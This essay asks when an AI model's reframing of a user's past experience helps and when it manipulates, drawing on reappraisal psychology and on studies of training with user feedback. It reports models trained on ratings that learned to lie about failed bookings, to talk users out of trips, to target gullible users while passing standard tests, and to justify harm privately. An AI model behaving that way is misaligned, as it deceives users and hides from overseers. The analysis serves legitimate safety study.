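# Helpful Reframing and Manipulation: Judging an AI System That Changes How Users See Past Events

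## How reframing changes the judgement of a past event

Reframing, which psychologists call cognitive reappraisal, means interpreting an event differently so that its emotional effect or the judgement of it changes. Someone who has lost a job may come to see the loss as a release from work they disliked, though the facts of the dismissal are the same. People reframe events for themselves and their friends, and therapists do it with patients. In the last few years, software built on large language models has begun to do it for anyone who types in a complaint.

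Reframing changes a person's appraisal of an event, which is their judgement of what it meant and how good or bad it was. Two people can appraise much the same event differently. *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two break-ups. Andy thinks his was his own fault and feels guilty, while Betty thinks hers was unfair and her partner's doing, and feels angry. To help them, a friend would have to tell Andy that a relationship takes work from both sides, but tell Betty that there may be something in the break-up for her to reflect on.

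A retrospective appraisal is a judgement people make about an event afterwards, based on their memory of it and what they have learned since. These judgements affect what people choose to do again, what they warn others against, and how they rate a service when a company asks. If a company trains an AI assistant on such ratings, the training rewards the assistant when customers come to see its advice more favourably, whether or not the advice was good.

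### The four parts of a retrospective appraisal

In an invented case, a woman takes an AI assistant's advice and pays €1,800 for a bookkeeping course, expecting an employer to accept its certificate. The employer refuses it. When she thinks back on the advice some weeks later, her judgement of it has four parts.

The remembered facts are the conversation with the assistant, the price, the refusal, and whatever she has found out since. Her causal interpretation is her account of why things went wrong. She may blame the assistant for not checking the employer's rules, the employer for being fussy, or herself for not ringing up first. She bought the course to get a certificate accepted, and by that standard it failed completely. Her feeling about it is probably some mixture of anger and embarrassment.

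Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If she comes to believe that nobody could have foreseen the refusal, her causal interpretation changes and the advice seems unlucky rather than careless, though she has still lost €1,800. If she instead stops asking whether the employer accepted the certificate and starts asking whether she can now keep a set of books, she remembers everything as before, but the course meets her new standard. She may also calm down and judge the same facts less harshly by the same standard.

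Psychologists draw a similar line with fewer divisions. Uusberg, Taxer and colleagues describe an appraisal as representing how a person's construal of a situation compares with their goals. It can shift through a change in the construal, which they call "reconstrual", or a change in the goals, which they call "repurposing". The construal includes both the facts and their causes, but separating these helps when judging whether someone has been misled. A person can check a price against a receipt, while an employer's refusal may have several defensible explanations. Appraisal theories also treat feeling as a result of the appraisal, not part of it. Feeling still belongs on the list because a person who has to give advice a numerical rating may go largely by how they feel about it.

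### Cognitive reappraisal in Gross's process model

The usual account of how reappraisal works is the process model of emotion regulation, developed by the psychologist James Gross. Emotion regulation is how people influence which emotions they have, when they have them, and how they experience and show them. Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, sorts these strategies by when they act on an emotion, mostly using the example of a big exam. A student can select the situation by having dinner with a funny friend the night before instead of joining a nervous study group. If the friend brings up the exam, the student can modify the situation by asking to talk about something else. People can also shift their attention, for example by counting ceiling tiles to get through an upsetting conversation. The student can change what the exam means, from a measure of human worth to "only a test". After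 the emotion has begun, the student can still change the response, for instance by hiding embarrassment after failing.

Reappraisal belongs to the fourth of these points, the change of meaning, which Gross calls cognitive change. He defines reappraisal narrowly, as construing a situation differently so that it has less emotional impact. But he notes that cognitive change can also strengthen an emotion or replace it with another, as when anger at a bully turns into pity. The wider sense is the useful one for judging advice, since a new interpretation can make a person's verdict on an event more or less favourable.

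Some of these options are no longer available once an event is past. The woman can't avoid or change the employer's refusal now. She can still turn her attention away from it, hide what she feels, or change what it means to her. Changing its meaning, or reappraisal, affects her judgement most directly. Of the four parts, reappraisal changes the causal interpretation and the standard, and the feeling changes as a result. The remembered facts should stay the same.

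There is some experimental evidence that people can feel differently about a scene and remember it just as well. Gross showed people a short film of an arm amputation. He asked one group to reappraise it, by thinking about it in such a way that they felt nothing, asked another to suppress any visible reaction, and let a third simply watch. Both instructed groups showed less disgust than the third, but only the reappraisal group felt less, and the suppression group had stronger bodily arousal than either of the others. Across the studies in his review, reappraisal had no effect on memory, while suppression impaired it. However, the participants in the film study did their own reappraising, on instruction, and nobody gave them new information about the film, true or false.

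An experiment from 1964 comes closer to that. As Gross recounts, Richard Lazarus and Elizabeth Alfert showed students a film of a circumcision ritual. Some heard a soundtrack that denied the pain and emphasized the joy of the occasion. They had lower skin conductance, a sign of less arousal, and reported more pleasant moods than students who watched without a soundtrack. Gross has doubts about the result because the study had methodological flaws and later attempts to repeat it failed. The study still helps clarify the concept, because psychologists have since counted it as early evidence for reappraisal even though the students didn't come up with the new interpretation themselves and part of it denied a fact.

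So reframing isn't necessarily honest or beneficial. Gross says emotion regulation is neither good nor bad in itself, because the strategies that let medical staff do their work can also dull a torturer's distress at a victim's pain. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, define it as attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others", which includes attempts by a friend, a therapist or a chatbot.

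### What people use it for, and how far AI tools have spread it

Clinicians use reappraisal mainly in cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment for emotional disorders, where patients learn to find other explanations for distressing situations and memories. Outside the clinic, people who habitually reappraise tend to report less depression and anxiety and more satisfaction with life, according to research summarised in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026). Much of this evidence is correlational, and people with easier lives may find reappraisal easier.

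Chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa offered scripted exercises of this kind before large language models became common. Tools built on language models work without a script. Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) tested one reframing tool with 15,531 participants on a large mental-health website in *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*. Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rewriting the Self* that such tools reach hundreds of thousands of users on mainstream platforms.

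The tools differ in whether the user or the AI reinterprets the event. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a chatbot that asks eleven questions, from "What is the situation?" to how a change in perspective might affect future reactions, and supplies no reframing of its own. Among 100 employees of a technology company, stress about the situation they described fell by 0.29 on a five-point scale. There was no comparison group, so some of that drop may have come from writing the problem down. Yang and colleagues tested a tool that rewrites a user's account of a stressful experience, keeping it in the first person. For their 28 participants, nearly all graduate students, negative emotion fell by an average of 0.61 on a five-point scale, but the sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93. Participants found the new version closer to the person they wanted to be but further from the person they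 were. One woman complained that the rewrite had smoothed over the "jagged parts" of her story, which she wanted to keep.

Language models are good at reframing by the measures researchers have used. In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared GPT-4 with trained humans in studies with 3,740 participants, and GPT-4 produced more effective reappraisals. Paying the humans for better work made them spend longer on it but did not close the gap. Telling people that a reappraisal came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but not by enough to put the humans ahead.

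Users also don't need a special tool. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults now use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five use them this way, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The figures are higher when the questions are broader. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe distress, almost half had done so.

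Hardly any surveys have asked about reframing by name. Verasight's *When people use AI for health*, a survey from September 2025, is an exception. In it, 32.5% of 353 respondents ticked coping strategies, an option that gave reframing and breathing prompts as examples. Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* reports that 22% of all adults in the same survey had used AI for mental-health or emotional support. If the 353 respondents are those users, about 7% of American adults have used AI for coping strategies, with a wide margin of error.

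That probably undercounts the people who receive reframing, because users who only want sympathy may get reframing too. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) analysed the replies of six general-purpose models to people seeking support online. Most replies followed one template. It opens by paraphrasing the problem and validating the feeling, and its later part can include reappraisal ("that was out of your control"). In the study where raters scored the replies for empathy, the models' replies scored higher than those by human writers.

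*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey in which 22% of American users of language models said they had felt manipulated. The figure covers every kind of use, and it is a poor measure of how often manipulation happens because people can't report a change in their judgement that they haven't noticed.

### Three messages about the bookkeeping course

Return to the woman with the useless certificate. Before she rates the advice, the assistant sends her one of three messages.

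- Message A: "The course failed in its main purpose, because the employer won't take the certificate. But four of its modules count towards the exam you are planning to take."
- Message B: "Setbacks often turn out to be what people needed."
- Message C: "Remember that what you mainly wanted from this course was to learn."

The statement about the modules in message A is true, and she did not know it. Message C is false. She wanted the certificate.

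Message A adds a fact. The course still failed by her original standard, but knowing about the modules gives her a reason to judge it by a second one, its usefulness for the exam. She already held that standard, since she was planning to take the exam anyway. The message does not change her causal interpretation. If the assistant was careless, it was still careless, and the four modules were luck. She could reasonably think better of the course without thinking better of the advice.

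Message B contains no fact about her course, no cause and no standard. It is about people in general, and because it includes the word "often", nothing that happens to her could prove it wrong. If it works, it does so by changing how she feels. That counts as reappraisal in Gross's sense if she starts to see the refusal as a turning point, but not if the kindly tone soothes her without her thinking anything new. The message may also annoy her. One participant in the study by Yang and colleagues could not visit his family because of his visa. When the tool suggested that he could find ways to stay connected, he dismissed this as "empty talk".

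Message C can change her standard for judging the course by misstating what she wanted when she paid for it, which is a matter of fact. If she accepts the false version, the employer's refusal becomes a side issue, and the course counts as a success because it taught her some bookkeeping. She then feels better about it for what looks to her like a good reason. In the earlier case, she decided for herself to ask whether she could now keep a set of books. She ended up with the same standard, but she knew that she had changed it, whereas after message C she believes it was her standard all along.

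Any of the three messages might leave her less upset and more favourable to the advice, and the usual criteria for a good reframe would not reliably distinguish them. *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023) takes three desirable outcomes from the psychotherapy literature: the person can relate to the new thought, it helps them overcome the old one, and they remember it next time. Accuracy is not among them, and message C could do well on all three. Requiring the message to be true would rule out C but leave both A and B, and B gives her nothing she could use to judge the advice better. Asking only which part of the appraisal has changed does not help either, since A and C both start from a belief about the facts and end by bringing in another standard. What makes one of these messages help and another manipulation, and which is B?

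## How training on later ratings can reward reframing

Which of the three messages an assistant sends depends largely on what its developer rewarded in training. Most developers have relied at least partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare an assistant's replies and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of reply they preferred more likely. People usually give these ratings right after reading the reply. The woman in the example would probably have rated the advice highly on the day she paid for her course, because the employer had not refused anything yet.

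### Why developers want ratings from after the outcome

A user who rates advice that early has to guess, in part, how it will turn out, and much of what she knows about it comes from the assistant. The assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making her more optimistic, even if she later regrets following the advice.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their impulsive plans. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That August, it added that it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

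The obvious remedy is hindsight feedback, which developers collect after the evaluator has seen how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which provides this feedback without making anyone wait for real consequences or suffer them. A language model simulates what a user would do after the advice and what would result, and the evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating. The final version of the paper appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

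Their argument depends on two definitions, both of which use the user's expected utility, EU(s, z; θ). This is how well things will go on average for a user with preferences θ who leaves the conversation in state of mind z, if the world is in state s.

- Foresight value: the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)
- Hindsight value: the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

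Here b is what the user believes about the world after the conversation, and P is the simulating model's estimate of the world, given its internal state w. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the assistant falsely says that a certain set has it. The shopper believes this, so the foresight value of the conversation is high. The simulating model represents the set as 4K, so the hindsight value is low. With hindsight value, the assistant's words can still make the shopper buy the television, but they don't affect the estimate of what the shopper will get.

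Liang and colleagues tested this with small chatbots that advised simulated customers. Only the chatbot could see every product's features. They scored true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed the customer's requirement. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During ordinary feedback training, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

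They then ran a study with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and gave a first rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

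| | Ordinary feedback training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. The purchases were hypothetical and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so the exact figures may not carry over to real shops. But the second ratings differed by more than a point, and the chatbot with the higher second rating also had higher true utility. Of these two kinds of training, hindsight is clearly better.

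### What the protection rests on

During training, the simulating model produces the outcome without seeing what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate. Its errors don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant can't gain by trying to cause them. The human study had a similar safeguard. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, no assistant spoke to them before they gave their second rating.

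The protection seems to lapse if the assistant talks with the user between the outcome and the rating. This is an inference from the reasoning of Liang and colleagues, who did not test that arrangement. An assistant rated before the outcome can raise its rating by changing what the user expects. If it is rated after a conversation about the outcome, it can still raise its rating by changing how the user interprets what happened.

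Companies that collect later ratings from real customers will often be in this position. A customer whose purchase has gone wrong may well go back to the assistant to complain or ask what to do next, and may rate the original advice only afterward. An assistant could also reframe a bad outcome in advance, by remarking at the time of purchase that a course is worth taking for the learning alone. The evaluators in RLHS consider both the earlier conversation and the outcome, so a remark like that might still affect their ratings.

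The shopping study also left participants little to reinterpret. The definitions keep the user's preferences θ fixed, and the researchers did much the same in practice by giving each participant a requirement. Someone told to find an 8K television can't easily decide that resolution never mattered. The woman with the useless certificate is freer to decide that the certificate wasn't what mattered to her, and message C encourages her to do so.

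### When the user's standards can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a user whose standards do change. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step t, the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to its next state, and a reward function R scores the step. R is ordinarily fixed, but in the dynamic-reward version it depends on the user's "cognitive state", which may change from step to step and which the agent may influence. Carroll and colleagues write this state as θ, which they use more broadly than Liang and colleagues do, to cover beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

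The same step can now have several scores, depending on which version of the user judges it, so a developer who wants a single total has to choose which version to use for each step. The *real-time reward* objective scores each step by the user's standards at that step. The *initial-reward* objective scores every step by the user's standards at the start, and the *final-reward* objective by the user's standards at the end.

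In their example, a man called Bob has an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step. As his natural self, Bob gives 10 points to a step in which the system does nothing and −100 to one in which it shows him the theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 points when it does nothing and 100 when it shows him the theories. The table gives the totals over three steps when Bob starts as his natural self. The sums run from step 0 to step n − 1, and θₙ is his cognitive state at the end.

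| Objective | Formula | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) | 30 | 100 |
| Initial reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀) | 30 | −300 |
| Final reward | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₙ) | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, natural Bob gives the first dose of conspiracy theories −100. By the next step he is a conspiracy theorist, so he gives the second and third doses 100 each, for a total of 100. Over two steps the total would be 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Influencing him therefore yields more reward than doing nothing only if there are at least three steps, because the later rewards then outweigh his first rating.

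Under final reward, the system has no early loss to make up for. Bob ends as a conspiracy theorist, and he scores all three steps by the standards he has at the end, including the step that converted him. Even with a single step, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10. This is why Carroll and colleagues call final reward "carte blanche" for influence. Bob's objection before his conversion doesn't count toward the total, so the system loses no reward by overriding it.

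There is still a good reason to use final reward, since people often do understand their situation better afterwards. The case for hindsight feedback depends on this too. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to final reward because evaluators judge a reply after it has affected them, and they suggest that this helps explain flattery and concealment in trained models. They grant that the comparison relies on simplifying assumptions. The comparison fits later ratings better, because when the woman fills in a form weeks after the purchase, she judges the whole episode by whatever standards she holds that day.

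Initial reward gives the better answer for natural Bob, but it fails if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts. The system then gets the highest score by keeping him one, even if he would have changed his mind. It would also give the woman no credit for deciding on her own to value the bookkeeping she had learned. Carroll and colleagues compare five more objectives, some of them meant to remove the incentive to influence people, and find a fault in each.

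One definition of influence compares a person with an inaction baseline, which is how the person's judgement would have developed had the system done nothing. By that definition, Bob's system influences him. Messages A, B and C would too if they worked, because beliefs and feelings are also part of a person's cognitive state. The comparison can show that a system influenced someone, but not whether the person is better off for it.

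Carroll and colleagues use a second story to show that the mathematics can't settle this either. Diana is tired and on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are exactly Bob's (10 and −100 when tired, −100 and 100 when energised), so a rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana, although some would call the nudge paternalistic.

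One reply is that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this in part, but they doubt that anyone could get all the relevant information out of people and into a reward function. A defender of real-time reward might also object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so terrible for natural Bob, he should score it far below −100, low enough to outweigh everything that comes later. But the other Bob could then raise his scores in reply, and so on without end. Because the numbers are invented, the example shows that these objectives can reward bad influence, but not how often they would do so in practice.

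### Ratings for the three messages

The numbers for the bookkeeping example are also invented. Suppose the woman uses the form to rate how well the advice has served her, on a scale from 1 to 5. The benchmark is her informed rating, which she would give if she knew all the relevant facts and was under no pressure. Suppose it is 2.5, a low score that includes some credit for the four modules.

| What the assistant sends | Her later rating | Gain over silence | Error (rating minus 2.5) |
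|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Message A (four modules count towards the exam) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Message B (setbacks often turn out well) | 3.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| Message C (you mainly wanted to learn) | 4.0 | 2.0 | +1.5 |

Without a message, her rating is half a point too low because she doesn't know about the modules. Message A raises it to the informed rating, so a rise after a message is not in itself a sign of manipulation. Message B raises it a full point above the informed rating, and message C raises it a point and a half above.

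Training that rewards the later rating selects message C. Many kinds of reinforcement learning make an action more likely if its reward is above average. If the assistant starts out choosing equally often among the four options, the average is 3.0. Message C is 1.0 above the average and message B is 0.5 above it, so both become more common. Message A is 0.5 below, so the assistant learns to send it less often, although it is the only option that leaves her with an accurate judgement. As the assistant sends message C more often, the average rises towards 4.0. Once the average passes message B's 3.5, message B becomes less common too.

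This can happen without anyone intending it or the assistant planning to deceive her. If the assistant occasionally tries something like message C, training on her later ratings reinforces it. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the message changes the standards by which she scores the whole episode, and the final-reward objective then uses the new standards. Filtering out false statements would remove message C, but training would then select message B, whose error is still a full point.

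In practice the developer would see the 4.0 but not the 2.5, because an informed rating can only be estimated. To the developer, a customer who has accepted message C looks like any other satisfied customer.

### What happens when developers train on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that training can produce strategies of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback and repeated the cycle of conversations and training until the ratings stopped rising.

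The experiments covered four settings. In one, a therapy-style chat, users wanted support for habits such as drug use. In the other three, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, asked political questions, or wanted to book a trip. Harmful behaviour appeared or grew in all four within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

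The booking setting comes closest to reframing. The model's booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted this, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it made them doubt the trip instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" As with message C, the bad result stays the same, but a user who no longer wants the ticket has no reason to mind.

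Williams and colleagues tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to change the behaviour in the therapy-style chats, even when it made up three quarters of the data.

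In a further experiment with therapy-style chats, the only users who rewarded harmful encouragement were those whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as before training. An assistant might be just as hard to catch if it learned to send message C only to people likely to believe it.

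The model's account of its motives was no help, because when the researchers let it reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's good.

The researchers designed the simulated users in these experiments to reward bad behaviour, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to show much. Users also gave their ratings during the conversation, not weeks later. The setting about trying something harmful is a partial exception, because users acted on the advice and their experience affected their later ratings. But the simulation made the harmful choice turn out well for them, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that a simple training method can produce manipulation that raises ratings, but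 not that later ratings would teach an assistant to misdescribe the past to real people.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provides later evidence from real users. The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it first had liked it.

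Meta deliberately trained a model on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, rewarded replies that were likely to receive a heart emoji, which users of Meta's chatbot gave to about one message in a thousand. In live tests, the version with the strongest reward received 28% more hearts than the version without it, but it scored lower for helpfulness and safety in offline tests. Heavy training on hearts could also teach the model to end its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users can spot that trick more easily than a false account of what they once wanted.

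Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They found very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, much harder to model. This difficulty may slow developers' move to later ratings, or lead them to use early signals that predict those ratings instead.

In *CogManip* (2026), researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 to pursue a goal such as steering the user towards one option or making the user more dependent. The models tended to use emotional control. Because these goals came from instructions rather than training, the result shows only that current models can use such tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments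 measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change.

The most direct evidence on later ratings comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, making their value judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential for any of these received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

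A smaller number of cases showed signs that the harm had actually happened. In some, users had sent messages that Claude drafted for them, for example to a partner or relative, and many of these users said they regretted it. These conversations were rated far below average, as the case for hindsight feedback would predict. In others, users had come to believe something false with Claude's encouragement, and ratings stayed above average. Most users who acted on such beliefs voiced no regret and went on believing them. The data are observational, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so they can't show what caused the difference. But it makes sense that hindsight lowers a rating only when the user can see that something went wrong, which a woman who has accepted message C can't do.

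## First test: did the facts, the interpretation or the feeling change?

If the woman's rating goes up after a message, she may have learned something true, come to believe something false, or calmed down. An assessor can tell these apart by checking the message for accuracy, without knowing why the assistant sent it.

The assessor first writes down every claim in the message, including implied ones. To find the implied claims, the assessor can ask what an ordinary person in the user's position would conclude, given that the assistant chose to send the message.

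| Message | Stated claims | Implied claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | The employer won't take the certificate. Four modules count towards her exam. | The course is still of some use to her. |
| B | Setbacks often turn out to be what people needed. | This one probably will too. |
| C | She mainly wanted to learn. | The employer's refusal matters little. |

Next, the assessor checks the factual claims. The exam board's rules will show whether the claim about the four modules is true. The log of the original conversation will probably show why she wanted a course, and message C fails that check. Nobody could check message B without first deciding what counts as a setback, what people need, and how often "often" is.

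Finally, the assessor asks whether the new interpretation fits the evidence better than the old one, since the old one may also be wrong. Suppose the user is convinced, without evidence, that the assistant's developer had a secret deal with the course provider. A message that persuades her that the assistant was merely careless makes her judgement more accurate, even though it raises her rating.

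### How cognitive therapists test a thought

Cognitive therapists have used a version of this procedure for decades. Their usual tool is the thought record, a worksheet where the client writes down an upsetting thought and the evidence for and against it. The woman's record might look like this, with feelings scored from 0 to 100.

| Line | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Situation | Tuesday evening, reading the employer's refusal |
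| Feelings | Shame 85, anger at the assistant 30 |
| Automatic thought | "I threw away €1,800. I can't be trusted with money." |
| Evidence for | I paid the €1,800. The employer won't take the certificate. I didn't ring them first. |
| Evidence against | I've paid my rent on time for nine years. I told the assistant which employer I had in mind, and it didn't tell me to check. Four modules count towards my exam. |
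| Balanced thought | "I made one expensive mistake, partly because I relied on careless advice. Some of the course will still be useful." |
| Feelings again | Shame 45, anger at the assistant 60 |

The situation line includes only what a camera could have recorded. The automatic thought mixes a claim about the money with a sweeping judgment of her character, and the therapist helps her separate them. On the evidence lines she writes things that someone else could check, so "I feel stupid" doesn't belong there. The balanced thought also has to account for the evidence supporting the automatic thought, which keeps the exercise from turning into reassurance. She did fail to ring the employer, and the balanced thought still calls the purchase a mistake.

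In the last line her shame has fallen by almost half, but her anger at the assistant has doubled because she now blames it for its part. An honest reappraisal can therefore make someone feel better about themselves and worse about their adviser. An assistant trained on her later ratings would get less reward if it helped her fill in this record properly.

Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy, called the working relationship behind such exercises "collaborative empiricism". The therapist and the client treat the thought as a hypothesis and look for evidence together, and the therapist isn't supposed to know the answer in advance. If they need more evidence, they can plan a way to get it. If the client is sure her friends would think she's an idiot, she might tell two of them about the course and see what they say.

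### Is this a form of gaslighting?

Some critics on social media call cognitive behavioural therapy gaslighting, which roughly means making people doubt their grasp of reality. Counselling Directory's *Is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) gaslighting?* presents both sides. The critics say therapists push clients to "reframe" facts into fiction, especially when the problem is serious trauma, poverty or racism. They also say that treatment is formulaic and that services are under pressure to show quick, cheap results. Defenders reply that these are faults of bad practice, and that good therapists treat clients as experts on their own lives.

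Joint testing answers part of the charge, because it can confirm the client's thought. A client who says "I can't pay off this debt on my wages" may be right. If the figures support this, an honest thought record leaves the thought unchanged, and the therapist should turn to the debt. The critics are right about a therapist who assumes that a painful thought must be distorted, because that therapist has skipped the test.

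The defence that these are only faults of practice is weaker than it looks, because any method can be defended that way. It also doesn't help the clients of a service that routinely makes the same mistake. The risk is probably greater with a chatbot, which usually gets only one side of a story and can't check it.

Therapists' aims of making an appraisal more realistic and making it less harmful can also conflict. *When the present visits the past* describes cognitive therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which memories of a trauma keep coming back against the person's will. The therapist helps the patient find the meaning of the worst moments and update it with appraisals that are more realistic, such as "I did not die", or "less toxic", such as "It was not my fault". The patient clearly survived, but whether they were at fault depends on what happened. A driver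 who caused a fatal crash while texting could not truthfully say "It was not my fault", even if that appraisal would be less toxic.

### Imagery rescripting

In imagery rescripting, the therapist and the patient deliberately imagine a past that didn't happen. Therapists use it to treat PTSD with good results, even though it looks like an obvious failure of accuracy.

*Imagery Rescripting* (Arntz, 2025) describes a twelve-session version of the therapy developed for adults with PTSD from childhood trauma. The patient imagines the event as if it were happening now, up to the most difficult moment, which therapists call the hotspot. In the first six sessions, the therapist then enters the imagined scene and changes it, perhaps by calling the police or shrinking the abuser, and looks after the child. In the last six, the patient enters the scene as an adult and rescues the child.

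Nobody claims that the police actually came. The patient is meant to conclude that the abuser was to blame and the child was not, which is true. Some patients keep blaming themselves because guilt lets them believe they could have prevented the abuse. Arntz also wants therapists to explain to these patients, with sympathy, the painful truth that they were powerless.

According to Arntz, rescripting changes the emotional meaning of a memory and leaves the factual details intact, but there are reasons to doubt this. People given false information about an event they witnessed often later report it as something they saw, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues) repeated a classic experiment using a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and found the same effect. Vividly imagining an event can also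 make people more confident that it happened. Lawyers therefore often advise victims to put off trauma therapy until after the trial, so that nobody can say it altered their testimony.

In *The dilemma of trauma-focused therapy*, Ganslmeier, Kunze and colleagues (2022) tested the worry by staging an unpleasant event, so that they knew its details. They put 100 students through a mock job interview before two stern judges. The students had to describe their strengths and weaknesses, count backwards from 1310 in steps of 13, and sing a children's song. Two days later, they all described the event from memory. Half then changed the event in their imagination until it felt good, and took home a recording of the session to replay three times. The other half sat outside the laboratory for 15 minutes. A week later, everyone described the event again.

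| Average number of details recalled | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with rescripting | 34.0 | 40.3 |
| Correct, without | 33.0 | 34.0 |
| Incorrect, with rescripting | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Incorrect, without | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The students who had done rescripting recalled about six more correct details than before and made no more mistakes, although the researchers had expected fewer correct details and more errors. On a set of 33 direct questions, such as what colour tops the judges wore, the two groups did equally well at one week and at three months. The gain in free recall may have come from the recordings, which began with the real event and so gave those students extra practice at remembering it. There was also little distress for rescripting to remove, because the students' negative mood was already near the bottom of the scale by the second session and stayed there.

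In *Does treating emotional memories come at a price?*, Aleksic, Ehring and colleagues used a similar interview with 253 healthy young adults, and this time the feeling did change. Participants had rescripting, imaginal exposure (reliving the event without altering it), EMDR (recalling it while following a moving light with their eyes) or no treatment. In the rescripting group, distress at the memory fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on a ten-point scale during the session. A week later, that group answered 58% of 30 multiple-choice questions about the event correctly, compared with 57% in the untreated group, 57% in the EMDR group and 60% in the imaginal exposure group. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers did not check how faithfully the therapists had delivered the treatments, so they caution that weak treatment might explain the lack of an effect on memory.

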